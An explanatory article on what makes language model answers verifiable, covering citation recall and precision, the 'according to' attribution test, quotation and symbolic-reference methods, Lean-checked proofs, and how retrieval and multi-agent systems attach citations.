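# Verifiability of language model outputs as a basis for trust

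## What it means for an answer to be verifiable

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns which word, or fragment of a word, tends to follow which. It answers a question by adding one fragment at a time to the text so far until the answer is complete. Further training makes the answers more helpful and usually more accurate, but no step in this loop checks a finished sentence against the world. A wrong date fits the grammar of a sentence as well as the right one does, so a reader cannot tell from fluency whether the sentence is true. Researchers call fluent but false output hallucination. A closed-book answer is one that the model writes from its training alone, without looking anything up. The model generates any references in such an answer the same way it generates the rest of the text.

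In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for the question, often through an ordinary search engine, and passes them to the model along with the question. The model can then use facts that were not in its training data, and it has a definite set of documents to cite. But it can still misread a document, mix in something from training, or cite one document for a claim that came from another.

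An answer is verifiable when a reader can check its statements against evidence supplied with it, usually cited sources. It can be verifiable even if nobody has checked it or parts of it are false. Developers of systems that cite sources hope that verifiability will give readers good grounds for trusting a system whose workings they cannot inspect. Whether it does depends on what counts as support and on much of what happens after the reader receives the answer.

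### The term and its source

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, took the word from Wikipedia. They were studying search products that reply with a written answer and in-line citations instead of a list of links, and they called verifiability a prerequisite for trusting one. Their definition has two halves, each with its own measure. Citation recall is the share of statements needing evidence that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statement they are attached to. (Four commercial products averaged 51.5% and 74.5% in early 2023.)

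Wikipedia lets almost anyone write, and readers seldom know who wrote a sentence or what that person knows. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, everything in an article must be attributable to a reliable, published source. Editors who add material must provide an in-line citation for quotations and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. The source must "directly support" the text, meaning that the information is explicitly there. A book held in a single archive or an article behind a paywall still counts, because someone can go and check it.

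Wikipedia editors must find a fact in a published source before adding it, even if they are certain it is true. The policy page once summarized this rule as "verifiability, not truth". The rule makes disputes easier to settle, because two strangers can argue indefinitely about what is true, but a third can open a book and check whether it contains a particular claim. Where reliable sources conflict, editors report the conflict.

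Wikipedia's *Verifiable but not false*, an explanatory page by its contributors, rejects many people's reading of the slogan as meaning that Wikipedia does not care about truth. According to *Verifiability, and truth*, a contributors' essay, content must also conform to known facts, so a published source is necessary for inclusion but not sufficient. MIT Technology Review's *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* makes a sharper complaint, that verifiability is an appeal to the authority of other publications. That is correct, and it is why the policy explains at such length which publications qualify.

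The standard of verifiability applied to search engines is stricter than Wikipedia's in one respect and looser in another. Wikipedia requires in-line citations only for certain material, whereas Liu and colleagues wanted one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a model can get anything wrong and not every reader finds the same things obvious. But Wikipedia treats the reliability of the source as part of verifiability, while the two citation measures test only whether the cited page supports the sentence, so a system could score perfectly while citing unreliable sources.

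Wikipedia articles are public, so any editor can tag a claim as failing verification or delete it. But a chatbot typically writes its answer for one person, and if that person does not check it, probably nobody will.

### The "according to" test

People can disagree about whether a source supports a statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A statement *s* is attributable to the passages *P* that the system supplied with it if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to *P*, *s*". Liu and colleagues used the same test in their audit.

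Their running example is a short exchange about George Harrison of the Beatles. A user asks for his first solo album, learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, from November 1968, and then asks how old he was. The system replies that he was 25. This reply can't be tested as it stands, because it doesn't say who "he" is or when he was 25. The evaluator first has to use the context to restate it in full as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out." Suppose the system supplies an encyclopedia paragraph that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, but not his age at the time. The statement still passes, because a hearer who can subtract will accept "according to this paragraph, he was 25".

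Whether a statement is supported can also depend on when someone makes it, as with "George Harrison died over 15 years ago." The formal definition therefore attaches a time *t* to every statement.

A harder case is a system that adds the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) and concludes that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but accepting the conclusion requires knowing that these three films make up the trilogy and assuming that all three figures refer to the theatrical versions. How much background knowledge the "generic hearer" has is a matter of judgment, and because the test requires "a chosen level of confidence", whoever runs it decides how strict it is. Wikipedia, by contrast, does not let its editors combine several sources to reach a new conclusion. This difference matters for a system whose selling point is drawing ten pages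 together into one paragraph, because much of what the paragraph adds comes from combining them.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded the quality of the source and the truth of the statement from the test, leaving both to other methods. The test also doesn't assess how the statement was produced. A model can write a statement from its training and then attach a page that happens to support it, which is called post-rationalization, and the statement will still pass. For a citation to be faithful, the source must also have influenced the model in producing the statement.

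Whether a source supports an answer is separate from whether the answer is true, so there are four possible combinations. Suppose an answer gives the year of Harrison's album and cites a page for it.

| | The cited page supports the statement | The cited page does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True: "It came out in 1968" | An encyclopedia entry that gives 1968 | An interview that never mentions the album |
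| False: "It came out in 1970" | A fan page that misprints the year as 1970 | An encyclopedia entry that gives 1968 |

A reader who opens the cited page will catch both cases on the right. The encyclopedia entry also gives the reader the correct year. The interview does not support the statement, which is true, so the reader has to look elsewhere to confirm it. The fan page is the troublesome case, because the check succeeds and leaves the reader more confident in a falsehood. Only some knowledge of the source, or a second source that did not copy from the first, would expose the error.

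### From a citation to a reason for trust

For a citation to give a reader good reason to rely on a statement, a chain of five conditions has to hold.

1. The source exists. Models sometimes produce a fabricated reference, to a work, court case or page that does not exist.
2. The source is reliable on the point at issue.
3. The source, read in context, supports the statement.
4. The reader can open the source and understand it.
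5. Somebody does in fact check.

A citation is less likely to meet all of these conditions than to meet any single one. If each of the first four held for nine citations in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about two in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

Existence, reliability and support are fixed when the system delivers the answer, whoever reads it, and a builder can work on them directly. Checking is up to the reader, or someone acting for the reader. Access and understanding depend on both the system and the reader. A system can supply a working link and the exact passage, but not a journal subscription or a grasp of statistics. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig wrote that he believed relativity physics is correct but admitted that he could not read the books and articles supporting that belief. Citing those articles to him would satisfy the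 first three conditions, but he still would not understand the evidence.

If the source exists, is reliable and supports the statement, then the statement is probably true, and a reader who relies on it without checking will come to no harm. Checking changes the reader's grounds for relying on the answer, but it does not improve the answer itself. To judge how valuable that change is, we have to distinguish trust from trustworthiness.

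Trust is a reader's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is whether the system merits that reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same division for people: trust is an attitude, trustworthiness a property. (Philosophers usually want more from trust than this. On a common view, someone we trust can betray us, whereas an alarm clock we rely on can only disappoint. For judging software the thinner sense will do.)

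Surveys measure how much people trust a system, which doesn't show whether the system is trustworthy. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill compared inferring trustworthiness from such surveys to an advertisement claiming that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. She argued that people need to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the untrustworthy, and that polls about how much others trust don't help them do this. A company that adds citations to its answers and sees user confidence rise therefore doesn't yet know whether it has helped its users. If the system is often wrong, confidence in it leads to overreliance, where users accept its output even when it is wrong.

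*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls trust in a system warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test for this, one can measure how much people trust the system, make the system worse or better, and measure again. If trust does not change, it was based on something else, such as a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so a user who judges by the interface may often be right, but that user's trust would not fall if the model got worse.

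Citations, like the interface, can raise trust in an answer even when readers don't check them. If every cited page were replaced with an irrelevant one, a reader who opens the pages would lose trust at once, but a reader who only likes to see the citation numbers would notice nothing. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 20 users of Microsoft's Copilot, citations made answers seem more trustworthy without participants feeling a need to check them. Such trust may still be appropriate, in the sense that the system deserves it, but *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that not all appropriate trust is warranted. A reader who trusts citations without checking them will extend the same trust to the next system, which may not deserve it.

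Jacovi and colleagues add that trust always concerns some particular undertaking, which they call a contract, and that any discussion of trust should make the contract explicit. With cited answers, it is easy to confuse the contract that the sources support the statements with the contract that the statements are true. High citation recall and precision are evidence that the sources support the statements. A reader who takes them as evidence that the statements are true is assuming that the sources are reliable.

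### If readers can check, why would they need trust?

Basing trust on checking is puzzling because checking can remove the need for trust. As O'Neill (2002) put it in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust". A reader who opens every source and confirms every sentence ends up believing the sources, and loses most of the time the answer was supposed to save. But if the reader trusts the answer without opening any source, the citations have provided no evidence for that trust. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a version of this problem between people, in which someone trusts a friend to drive straight home but then secretly follows the friend's car the whole way, and by the end no longer seems to be trusting the friend.

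One reply is that checking comes in degrees. A little monitoring plausibly leaves trust intact, although philosophers have found it hard to say how much is too much. O'Neill's own account of well-placed trust requires only limited checking. She argued that we place trust well when we can trace specific claims to particular sources and run some checks on how reliable those sources are. The claims a reader checks then serve as a sample for judging the ones the reader doesn't check.

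If a share *q* of a system's citations fail to support their statements, the chance that *n* randomly chosen citations all pass is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of ten clean checks is about 6% for a system that fails a quarter of the time, and about 60% for one that fails one time in twenty. Ten clean checks are therefore decent evidence that a system is not terrible, but poor evidence that it is excellent. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more at the usual 95% confidence level takes 59 clean checks.

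Nobody makes 59 checks on one answer, though a regular user might over some months. Even then, as Jacovi and colleagues point out about evaluation in general, good results justify trust only where the tested cases match those in which someone will later rely on the system. Accurate citations in answers about European capitals are little evidence that citations about drug interactions will be accurate. A sample also gives only an error rate, so a sentence that determines a patient's dose still needs its own check. The checks also have to be independent. O'Neill observed that reading extra copies of a newspaper does not make its stories more credible. Similarly, confirming a claim on a second website adds no credibility if that site copied it from the first.

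The other reply is that somebody else can do the checking. Hardwig's paper is the classic defense of this idea. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig argued that B can then rationally believe the claim, even if B could not follow A's evidence. He thought the alternative absurd, since nobody can personally verify more than a small fraction of what they believe. This includes scientists. He remarked that most footnotes that cite references are appeals to authority, and one of his examples is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

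Hardwig held that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim. Some later philosophers find that notion of evidence too narrow and would count an expert's word as evidence in its own right. Hardwig's condition that the chain of appeals must end with someone who has the evidence holds on either view, and it matters more here than the dispute.

A reader of a cited answer relies on the system to report a source and on the source's author to have investigated the matter. If the source supports the statement, its author has looked into it, but if the source doesn't, the author looked into something else, and no one may have investigated the statement. The reader sees the same citation number in either case.

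It is also less clear than on Wikipedia who else has checked the answer. Reviewers and editors may have examined the source, but they never saw the model's sentence about it, and other users received different answers. Outsiders can examine the system as a whole by testing many of its answers and publishing the results, and Jacovi and colleagues accept expert opinion of this kind as one route to warranted trust for non-experts. O'Neill's work on audit suggests two cautions. Auditors need to be trustworthy themselves, so readers still have to decide whom to trust. And an audit helps the public only if ordinary people can use what it reports. For a cited answer, readers would need to know at least whether the audit covered the current version of the product and questions like their own, and whether it assessed the quality of the sources or only whether they matched the text.

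## Choosing what evidence the answer shows

How much work it takes to check an answer depends on the form of the evidence shown with it. If a system cites only a forty-page report, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. Quoting that sentence along with the citation saves the reader the search.

| Evidence | What software can settle | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a whole document | The link opens | Find the relevant passage, then decide whether it supports the statement |
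| Link to a passage | The passage is there | Read it in context and decide whether it supports the statement |
| Verbatim quotation | The words occur in the document | Decide whether they support the whole statement, and whether the context changes their meaning |
| Value copied from a data field | The value matches the field | Check that it is the right field and that the words around the value are correct |
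| Calculation or program | Rerunning it gives the same result | Judge whether it is the right calculation on the right data |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Judge whether the formal statement means what the prose says |

In every row but the last, the reader also has to decide whether to believe the document or the data.

### Quoting word for word

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system designed to spare readers the search for the right passage. It used a further-trained version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model. The system sent the user's question to Google Search and gave the model long extracts from the results. The model then wrote a short answer, the title of a document and a quotation from it, separated by fixed punctuation so that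 software could tell them apart. The software could block any continuation of the quotation that did not match the document, which made misquotation impossible. Even without this constraint, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after brief training. The system wrote up to 64 candidate answers and showed the one that scored highest with a second model, which was trained to predict which answers people would prefer.

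Paid raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The best versions of GopherCite passed both tests on 80% of 115 factual questions from Google users, and on 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Answers and passages chosen by human annotators passed on 83.5% of the factual questions.

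Exact copying did little on its own, because a genuine quotation can still be the wrong one. When the researchers merely prompted the original Gopher model and forced its quotations to match the documents, only 21% of its answers to the Reddit questions passed.

GopherCite could also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" if its best candidate scored below a threshold. Declining about 30% of the questions raised the pass rate on the rest to 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations. Out of 100 factual questions, bad answers would fall from 20 to 7, but good answers would also fall, from 80 to 63. Whether declining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does.

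Menick and colleagues warned that a supported answer can still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reports the company's slogan. Raters marked this as plausible and supported, although they had been instructed not to pass an answer they knew to be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers from models, 59% of the system's answers were plausible and supported but only 22% were true.

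Part of the trouble comes from requiring a quotation. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the system has little to quote in support of the true answer. It did better on the question of how much of the brain people use, because articles debunk the 10% myth. For other true statements, the evidence is too spread out to quote. "No US President was ever an AI researcher" follows from a list of every president's occupations, but it is unlikely to appear in any short passage. An accurate quotation can also be badly chosen, for example if it comes from one striking study that several others failed to replicate.

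### What synthesis costs the person checking

Quotations are easy to check partly because the system has done so little to them. A reader who wants the gist of ten pages, or an explanation for a child, wants the system to do more. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured what the extra work costs. They defined five kinds of answer:

- **Extractive:** a list of extracts from the sources, as in search results.
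- **Quoted:** exact quotations, joined by as few other words as possible.
- **Paraphrased:** reworded sentences, each with the same information as the quotations it cites.
- **Entailed:** sentences that may drop details and draw conclusions, but add nothing that the quotations do not imply.
- **Abstractive:** sentences that may also contain claims with no source.

Let *Q* be the set of quotations cited for a sentence *u*. A paraphrase and its quotations must imply each other (*Q* ⇔ *u*), while an entailed sentence only has to follow from the quotations (*Q* ⇒ *u*). Because of this looser condition, an entailed answer can be short. One test question asks whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer joins four sentences about the films and directors but doesn't answer the question. The entailed answer begins with "No" and names an Argentine and a British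 director.

For each of 480 questions, GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer from source extracts, then rewrote it in each of the three looser styles. Because all the versions started from the same quotations, differences between them come mainly from the rewriting, not the choice of sources. The study also tested two systems that could attach citations after writing, GPT-4 with a Google citation service and Google's Gemini. The questions included ordinary searches, requests to explain something to a third-grader, multi-step puzzles and medical queries. Thirty-one trained annotators rated the answers and timed their own checks.

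As answers moved further from their sources, usefulness ratings rose by up to 200%, by the researchers' calculation, while citation recall, which they call coverage, fell by more than half. Coverage was 43% for GPT-4 with the citation service and 15% for Gemini. Annotators took up to three times as long to check a sentence from the freest answers as one from a quoted answer, and even simple paraphrase added more than 40% to the checking time. They had to check that the rewording was faithful as well as that the source was relevant.

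The usefulness ratings did not measure accuracy, since annotators often lacked the knowledge to judge it. Annotators rated Gemini's answers about as useful as the entailed ones, even though Gemini's citations covered far fewer sentences. A developer who tunes a system on user ratings alone could make it less verifiable without noticing.

Worledge and colleagues found that only three of 1,383 sampled citations in quoted answers did not support the text, all because the system had taken a passage out of context. In an answer about the right to property in India, for example, the system quoted a statement from a multiple-choice question as fact, an error that a string match would not have caught.

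They recommend extracts and quotations when the stakes are high and the sources are already readable, as when a lawyer is looking for case materials, and free synthesis for tasks such as brainstorming. The hard cases are in between. A patient who needs a medical record in plain language cannot use quotations from it, but would also struggle to notice a mistake in the rewriting.

### Fluent sentences with quotations attached

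One compromise is to let the model write freely and attach a quotation to each statement. Current products can do this without the special training that GopherCite needed. Anthropic's documentation, *Citations*, describes a feature of its Claude models in which software splits each supplied document into sentences. The model writes its answer and marks which sentences support each claim. The software then turns those marks into the cited text and its location, which is a character range for plain text or a page range for a PDF. Because the model doesn't retype the passage, it can't garble it. Anthropic also reports in a developer guide that the feature does not return citations to documents or locations outside those supplied, and that its citations had higher recall and precision in testing than those from prompting alone.

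Splitting a document by sentence can separate "This does not apply to children" from the recommendation it qualifies. The model can cite several consecutive sentences together, and developers can supply their own blocks, which suits transcripts and lists. The feature cannot cite images, including scanned PDFs without extractable text. A developer who instructs the model to return only structured data may get few citations or none. Anthropic tells developers to check that every field has a value and a citation even when they use the recommended format, because the interface does not guarantee either.

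When the model types out quotations itself, software has to compare them with the document, and searching for identical text is too strict. In *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions and answers on Canadian law, the model kept joining the opening words of a provision to the relevant subparagraph and leaving out the text between. Lawyers routinely quote statutes this way, but a search for identical text would have classed the quotations as fabricated. The project's software therefore sorted quotations into grades, from identical text, through text that differs only in spacing or punctuation, to fragments that each occur in the act. It discarded any question with a quotation that fit none of the grades.

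Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tried using software to repair inexact quotations. They asked two small open models to follow each claim with a document's identifier and an exact passage from it. On biomedical questions one of them, Qwen3-8B, scored 58 out of 100 for citing the right documents and 6 for the right passages. The passage score measures overlap with passages chosen in advance, so a different passage that supports the claim equally well counts as a miss. When software replaced each inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document, Qwen's passage score on a set of general questions rose from 13 to 62, but the other model's score on biomedical questions fell from 29 to 21.

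A builder who uses such repairs should show the reader the document's wording, not the model's. If the model has dropped a "not", the reader can then see the mistake in the original sentence.

Even perfect quotations may leave out part of what a reader needs. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 222 synthetic clinical questions. The models were given relevant sections of heart disease and diabetes guidelines and told to attach a verbatim quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked whether the quotations were genuine. Another language model, which saw only the question, the claim and its quotations, then judged whether the quotations supported every point in the claim.

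| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached genuine quotations to more than 90% of their claims, but no model's quotations fully supported more than 78% of its claims. Quotations that fell short usually supported part of the claim. For example, an answer might say that a guideline recommends a drug for adults over 40 with diabetes, while the quotation contains the recommendation but not the age. A reader in a hurry would see the drug's name in both places and miss that the age is unsupported.

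In most cases the missing evidence was available. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of claude-opus-5's claims with full support rose from 37% to 85%. Most of its claims were therefore sound by the judge's standard, but the model had shown too little of the evidence. A builder can add a similar search before delivering an answer, though it will probably find nothing for some claims.

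### Values, formulas and programs

If the evidence is a table or database, the model does not need to copy the figures at all. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, had models write the name of a data field wherever a value belonged, and software filled in the value afterwards. Suppose a bicycle shop's records contain three fields: `shop` is "Leith", `march` is 412 and `april` is 389. The model writes:

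> The {{shop}} shop sold {{april}} bicycles in April, {{march - april}} fewer than in March, because of the rain.

The software turns this into:

> The Leith shop sold 389 bicycles in April, 23 fewer than in March, because of the rain.

A reader who points at "389" can see the field it came from, and one who points at "23" can see the subtraction. The model doesn't type these figures, so it can't mistype them. It could still name the wrong field and so give a real sales figure for the wrong month. The model does write the word "fewer", which would be wrong if April had been the better month. No field supports the claim about the rain. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around accurate references can be false, and two traceable numbers in the sentence may well make the claim about the rain look better supported than it is.

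In summaries of basketball games, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both pointed to the right field in the data more than 99% of the time. Software that searched the finished text for each value in the data and linked every match was right only 35% to 46% of the time. The same number can appear in many fields of a basketball table, so the model has to provide the link as it writes. Readers with these links checked summaries about 20% faster but caught no more errors.

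The subtraction in the bicycle example is already a small program, and longer calculations can be written the same way. In the researchers' tests, GPT-4 scored 95% on school math problems whether it worked in prose, in formulas of this kind or in a full program. On a version of the problems with numbers of up to seven digits, it scored 64% with prose, 75% with formulas and 79.5% with programs. Handing the arithmetic to software removed one source of error, but many of the remaining mistakes with formulas came from setting up the problem in a way that looked sensible but was wrong.

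Rerunning a calculation has the same limitation. If an answer comes with its data and code, anyone can confirm that the code produces the stated result and see how the result changes under different assumptions. But a program that averages the wrong column will give the same wrong average every time. A reader who cannot read code learns little from a rerun except that nobody made up the number.

### Proofs that a computer can check

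Mathematics allows a much stronger check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small software component called the kernel can test every step. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, and about 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

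If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, the proof's basic assumptions. This holds whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and even if nobody can follow it. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code ran to 13 million lines, far more than anyone would read. A reader can leave checking the proof to the kernel, but still has to compare the formal statement with the theorem as the paper states it in words.

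Xena illustrates the comparison with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version about all "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any supposed proof.

Trying to prove the statement would expose that mistake, but not one that makes a statement easier to prove. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote seven tiny files that all build successfully, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the seven use misleading definitions or types and pass every automated check, including one by a separately written kernel. For instance, if a file defines "5" to mean 4, the proof is valid. Only someone who reads the statement and the definitions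 behind it will catch these three.

A less contrived problem is code that proves something true, but less than the paper claims. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had posted the code alongside the papers without claiming that it proved the main theorems, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed that it did.

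Comparing the statements takes a minute for Fermat's theorem but can take far longer for other theorems. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalog of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. The author considers the successful proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because an error in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

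The kernel is software too, and AI systems became good at finding bugs in it during 2026. Lean's creator describes the response in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). A single command now rechecks a proof with several independently written kernels, on the reasoning that they are unlikely to share a bug. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the tools used to build it. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians checked it with con-leche, according to *Riemann con leche* (2026) by Breitner, the kernel's creator.

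In principle, anyone can repeat such a check, but it may need a powerful computer. The Xena post reports that its author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of code, and declined to vouch for them until the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The author also ran the code in isolation from the rest of the computer, since code from an AI system could in theory delete a user's files. This precaution is sensible for any program that comes with an answer.

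Most answers people want from language models can't be checked the way Lean checks a theorem. To check "this drug is safe in pregnancy" that way, people would have to define "safe" formally and agree on axioms from which a drug's safety follows. Doctors instead weigh trials and case reports of uneven quality, and may reasonably disagree. A formal proof requires human judgment mainly about the statement and its definitions, and once a competent person has checked those, the result holds for every later reader of the same code. With a cited answer in prose, software can confirm that the quoted words are in the document, but a person or another fallible language model has to judge whether they support each sentence. The next user will probably get different sentences, so someone has to judge those too.

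## How a model comes to attach a citation

A citation number looks the same to the reader however the system produced it. The model may have recalled the reference from training, written the number while reading a retrieved passage, or received the passage first and written the sentence from it. Or software may have searched for a source after the answer was finished. Each method allows different mistakes, so a builder who knows which one a system uses knows what to check.

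### Recalling a reference

A model answering closed-book, without retrieval, can produce likely authors, a likely title and a link in the right format whether or not the work exists, because its training data contained a great many references. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, note that such models, especially early versions of ChatGPT, commonly gave broken links and invented titles and authors. They consider these mistakes relatively easy to spot, since a reader who looks for the work won't find it. A real reference can still mislead, because the model may reproduce a title from other papers' bibliographies without having learned what the paper found.

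### Writing markers while reading

In the usual form of RAG, software numbers the retrieved passages and instructs the model to put the number of the matching passage after each statement. According to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, 58% of methods that draw on outside evidence retrieve it before the model writes and 18% retrieve it afterwards.

If software turns each citation number into a link and rejects numbers that match no passage, the model cannot cite a source that does not exist. But *C²-Cite* (2026) points out that producing the answer and its citations in one pass is efficient but depends on how well the model follows the format in its instructions. The model can still leave a number out or write the wrong one.

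Wallat and colleagues use the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" to illustrate a subtler problem. Suppose one retrieved document states this and another states that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that learned the answer in training may cite the first document because it matches that answer, which is post-rationalization, or the second because it contains the word "Berlin". A reader who opens the cited document can catch the second mistake but not the first, because a model that had relied on the document would have written the same sentence with the same citation.

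### Searching for a source afterwards

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that finds sources for text that any model has already written. In one example, a passage claims that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. A language model turns the passage into questions, such as how often nostrils switch. For each question, software fetches five pages through Google Search and picks the most relevant four-sentence extract. The language model then checks whether the extract and the passage give the same answer. In this case the extract gives the interval as about two hours, so the model changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the rest alone. The finished passage comes with up to five extracts as evidence.

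Many sentences had no matching source as first written. The editing raised the share that human raters judged to be supported from 35% to 43% in factual answers and from 13% to 28% in conversational ones. Most sentences still lacked full support, and the system tended to keep claims it had found no evidence for, so a reader who sees five extracts below a passage can't assume that they support all of it.

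The choice of search terms can also bias the result. When the researchers searched for the statement that California produces the most peaches, they found an article supporting it. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article with South Carolina as the answer. Edits could also make the text worse. The system changed a television series' original broadcaster from NBC to MeTV, which only showed reruns, because of a page advertising the series on MeTV. In another passage, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand.

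Wallat and colleagues call citations unfaithful by design when they are added after an answer is written, because the source played no part in producing the answer. Edits like the one about nostrils are an exception, since the "2 hours" came from the cited article.

Some systems gather documents before writing a report but add the citations afterward. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from 2025, describes a lead agent that sends other agents to search and then combines their findings into a report. A separate citation agent then goes through the report and the documents to work out where citations belong. The page that informed a sentence is probably among those documents, but the citation agent has to infer which one.

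Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared eight methods on four datasets and recommend adding citations afterwards when the stakes are high. Human raters found every claim supported in 78% of answers cited afterwards, against 69% of answers cited during writing. The automatic scores are harder to interpret because two of them seem inconsistent. On one dataset, citing during writing scored 94% for correctness, which combines precision and recall, but 27% for coverage, which the paper defines almost exactly as it defines recall. If recall were also 27%, correctness could not exceed 43%. The effect of retrieval is clearer, and it was large whichever way a system cited. On the same dataset, retrieval raised the correctness of citations added during writing from 27% to 77%.

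### Choosing the passage first

In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), the model chooses what to cite before it writes. It first copies relevant passages from the documents, and software discards any that it can't find there word for word. The model then groups the passages by planned sentence and writes each sentence from its group. That group automatically becomes the sentence's citation, so every sentence has one.

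The researchers compared this method with a model that wrote its own markers and cited whole documents. For question answering, human raters judged 94% of sentences supported, against 88% for the ordinary method, and took 35 seconds to check an answer instead of 59. For summaries of several documents, checking took less than half as long, but support fell from 89% to 80%, partly because a short passage leaves out material that a whole document includes. Of 109 sentences that raters marked as unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same sentence of the source or the next one. The model could still see the text around its chosen passages and sometimes used that text.

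| How the system produces the citation | What this rules out | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls it in a closed-book answer | Nothing | Fabricated references, and real works that do not support the statement |
| Writes a marker while reading passages | Fabricated references, if software matches every marker to a retrieved passage | Missing markers, markers for the wrong passage, post-rationalization |
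| Searches after writing | Fabricated references | Searches that favor the claim, claims left without a source, edits based on a misleading page, post-rationalization |
| Selects passages, then writes from them | Fabricated references and sentences without a citation | Details from outside the selected passages, and passages that misrepresent their document |

All four procedures can cite an unreliable source.

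### One claim passing through several agents

A deep research system searches the web at length and writes a long report with citations. It usually divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a planner drafts an outline. A search service returns extracts from web pages, along with a summary of the top three results. Researcher agents turn these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the report from the notes.

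Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. In one AI-Q run about the US Space Force's new office for cislunar space (the region between the Earth and the Moon), the search summary included a claim that the office's tracking data would go into joint databases. None of the pages it summarized contained that claim. A researcher agent repeated it in its notes and attached the addresses of two real articles that the search had returned. The orchestrator then wrote "Public reporting indicates" and mentioned "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA [space situational awareness] databases", citing three real sources. Neither agent had misreported what it received, but the report's wording suggested that journalists had confirmed the claim.

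A true claim can end up with the wrong citation or none. In another run, a researcher agent found figures for pension funds' investments in infrastructure but attributed them in its notes to an OECD report that did not support them. The orchestrator copied the figures and the wrong citation. In a third run, the notes correctly cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the orchestrator paraphrased the point without the citation. Material from AI-Q's planner poses a similar risk, because its outline contains no citations by design.

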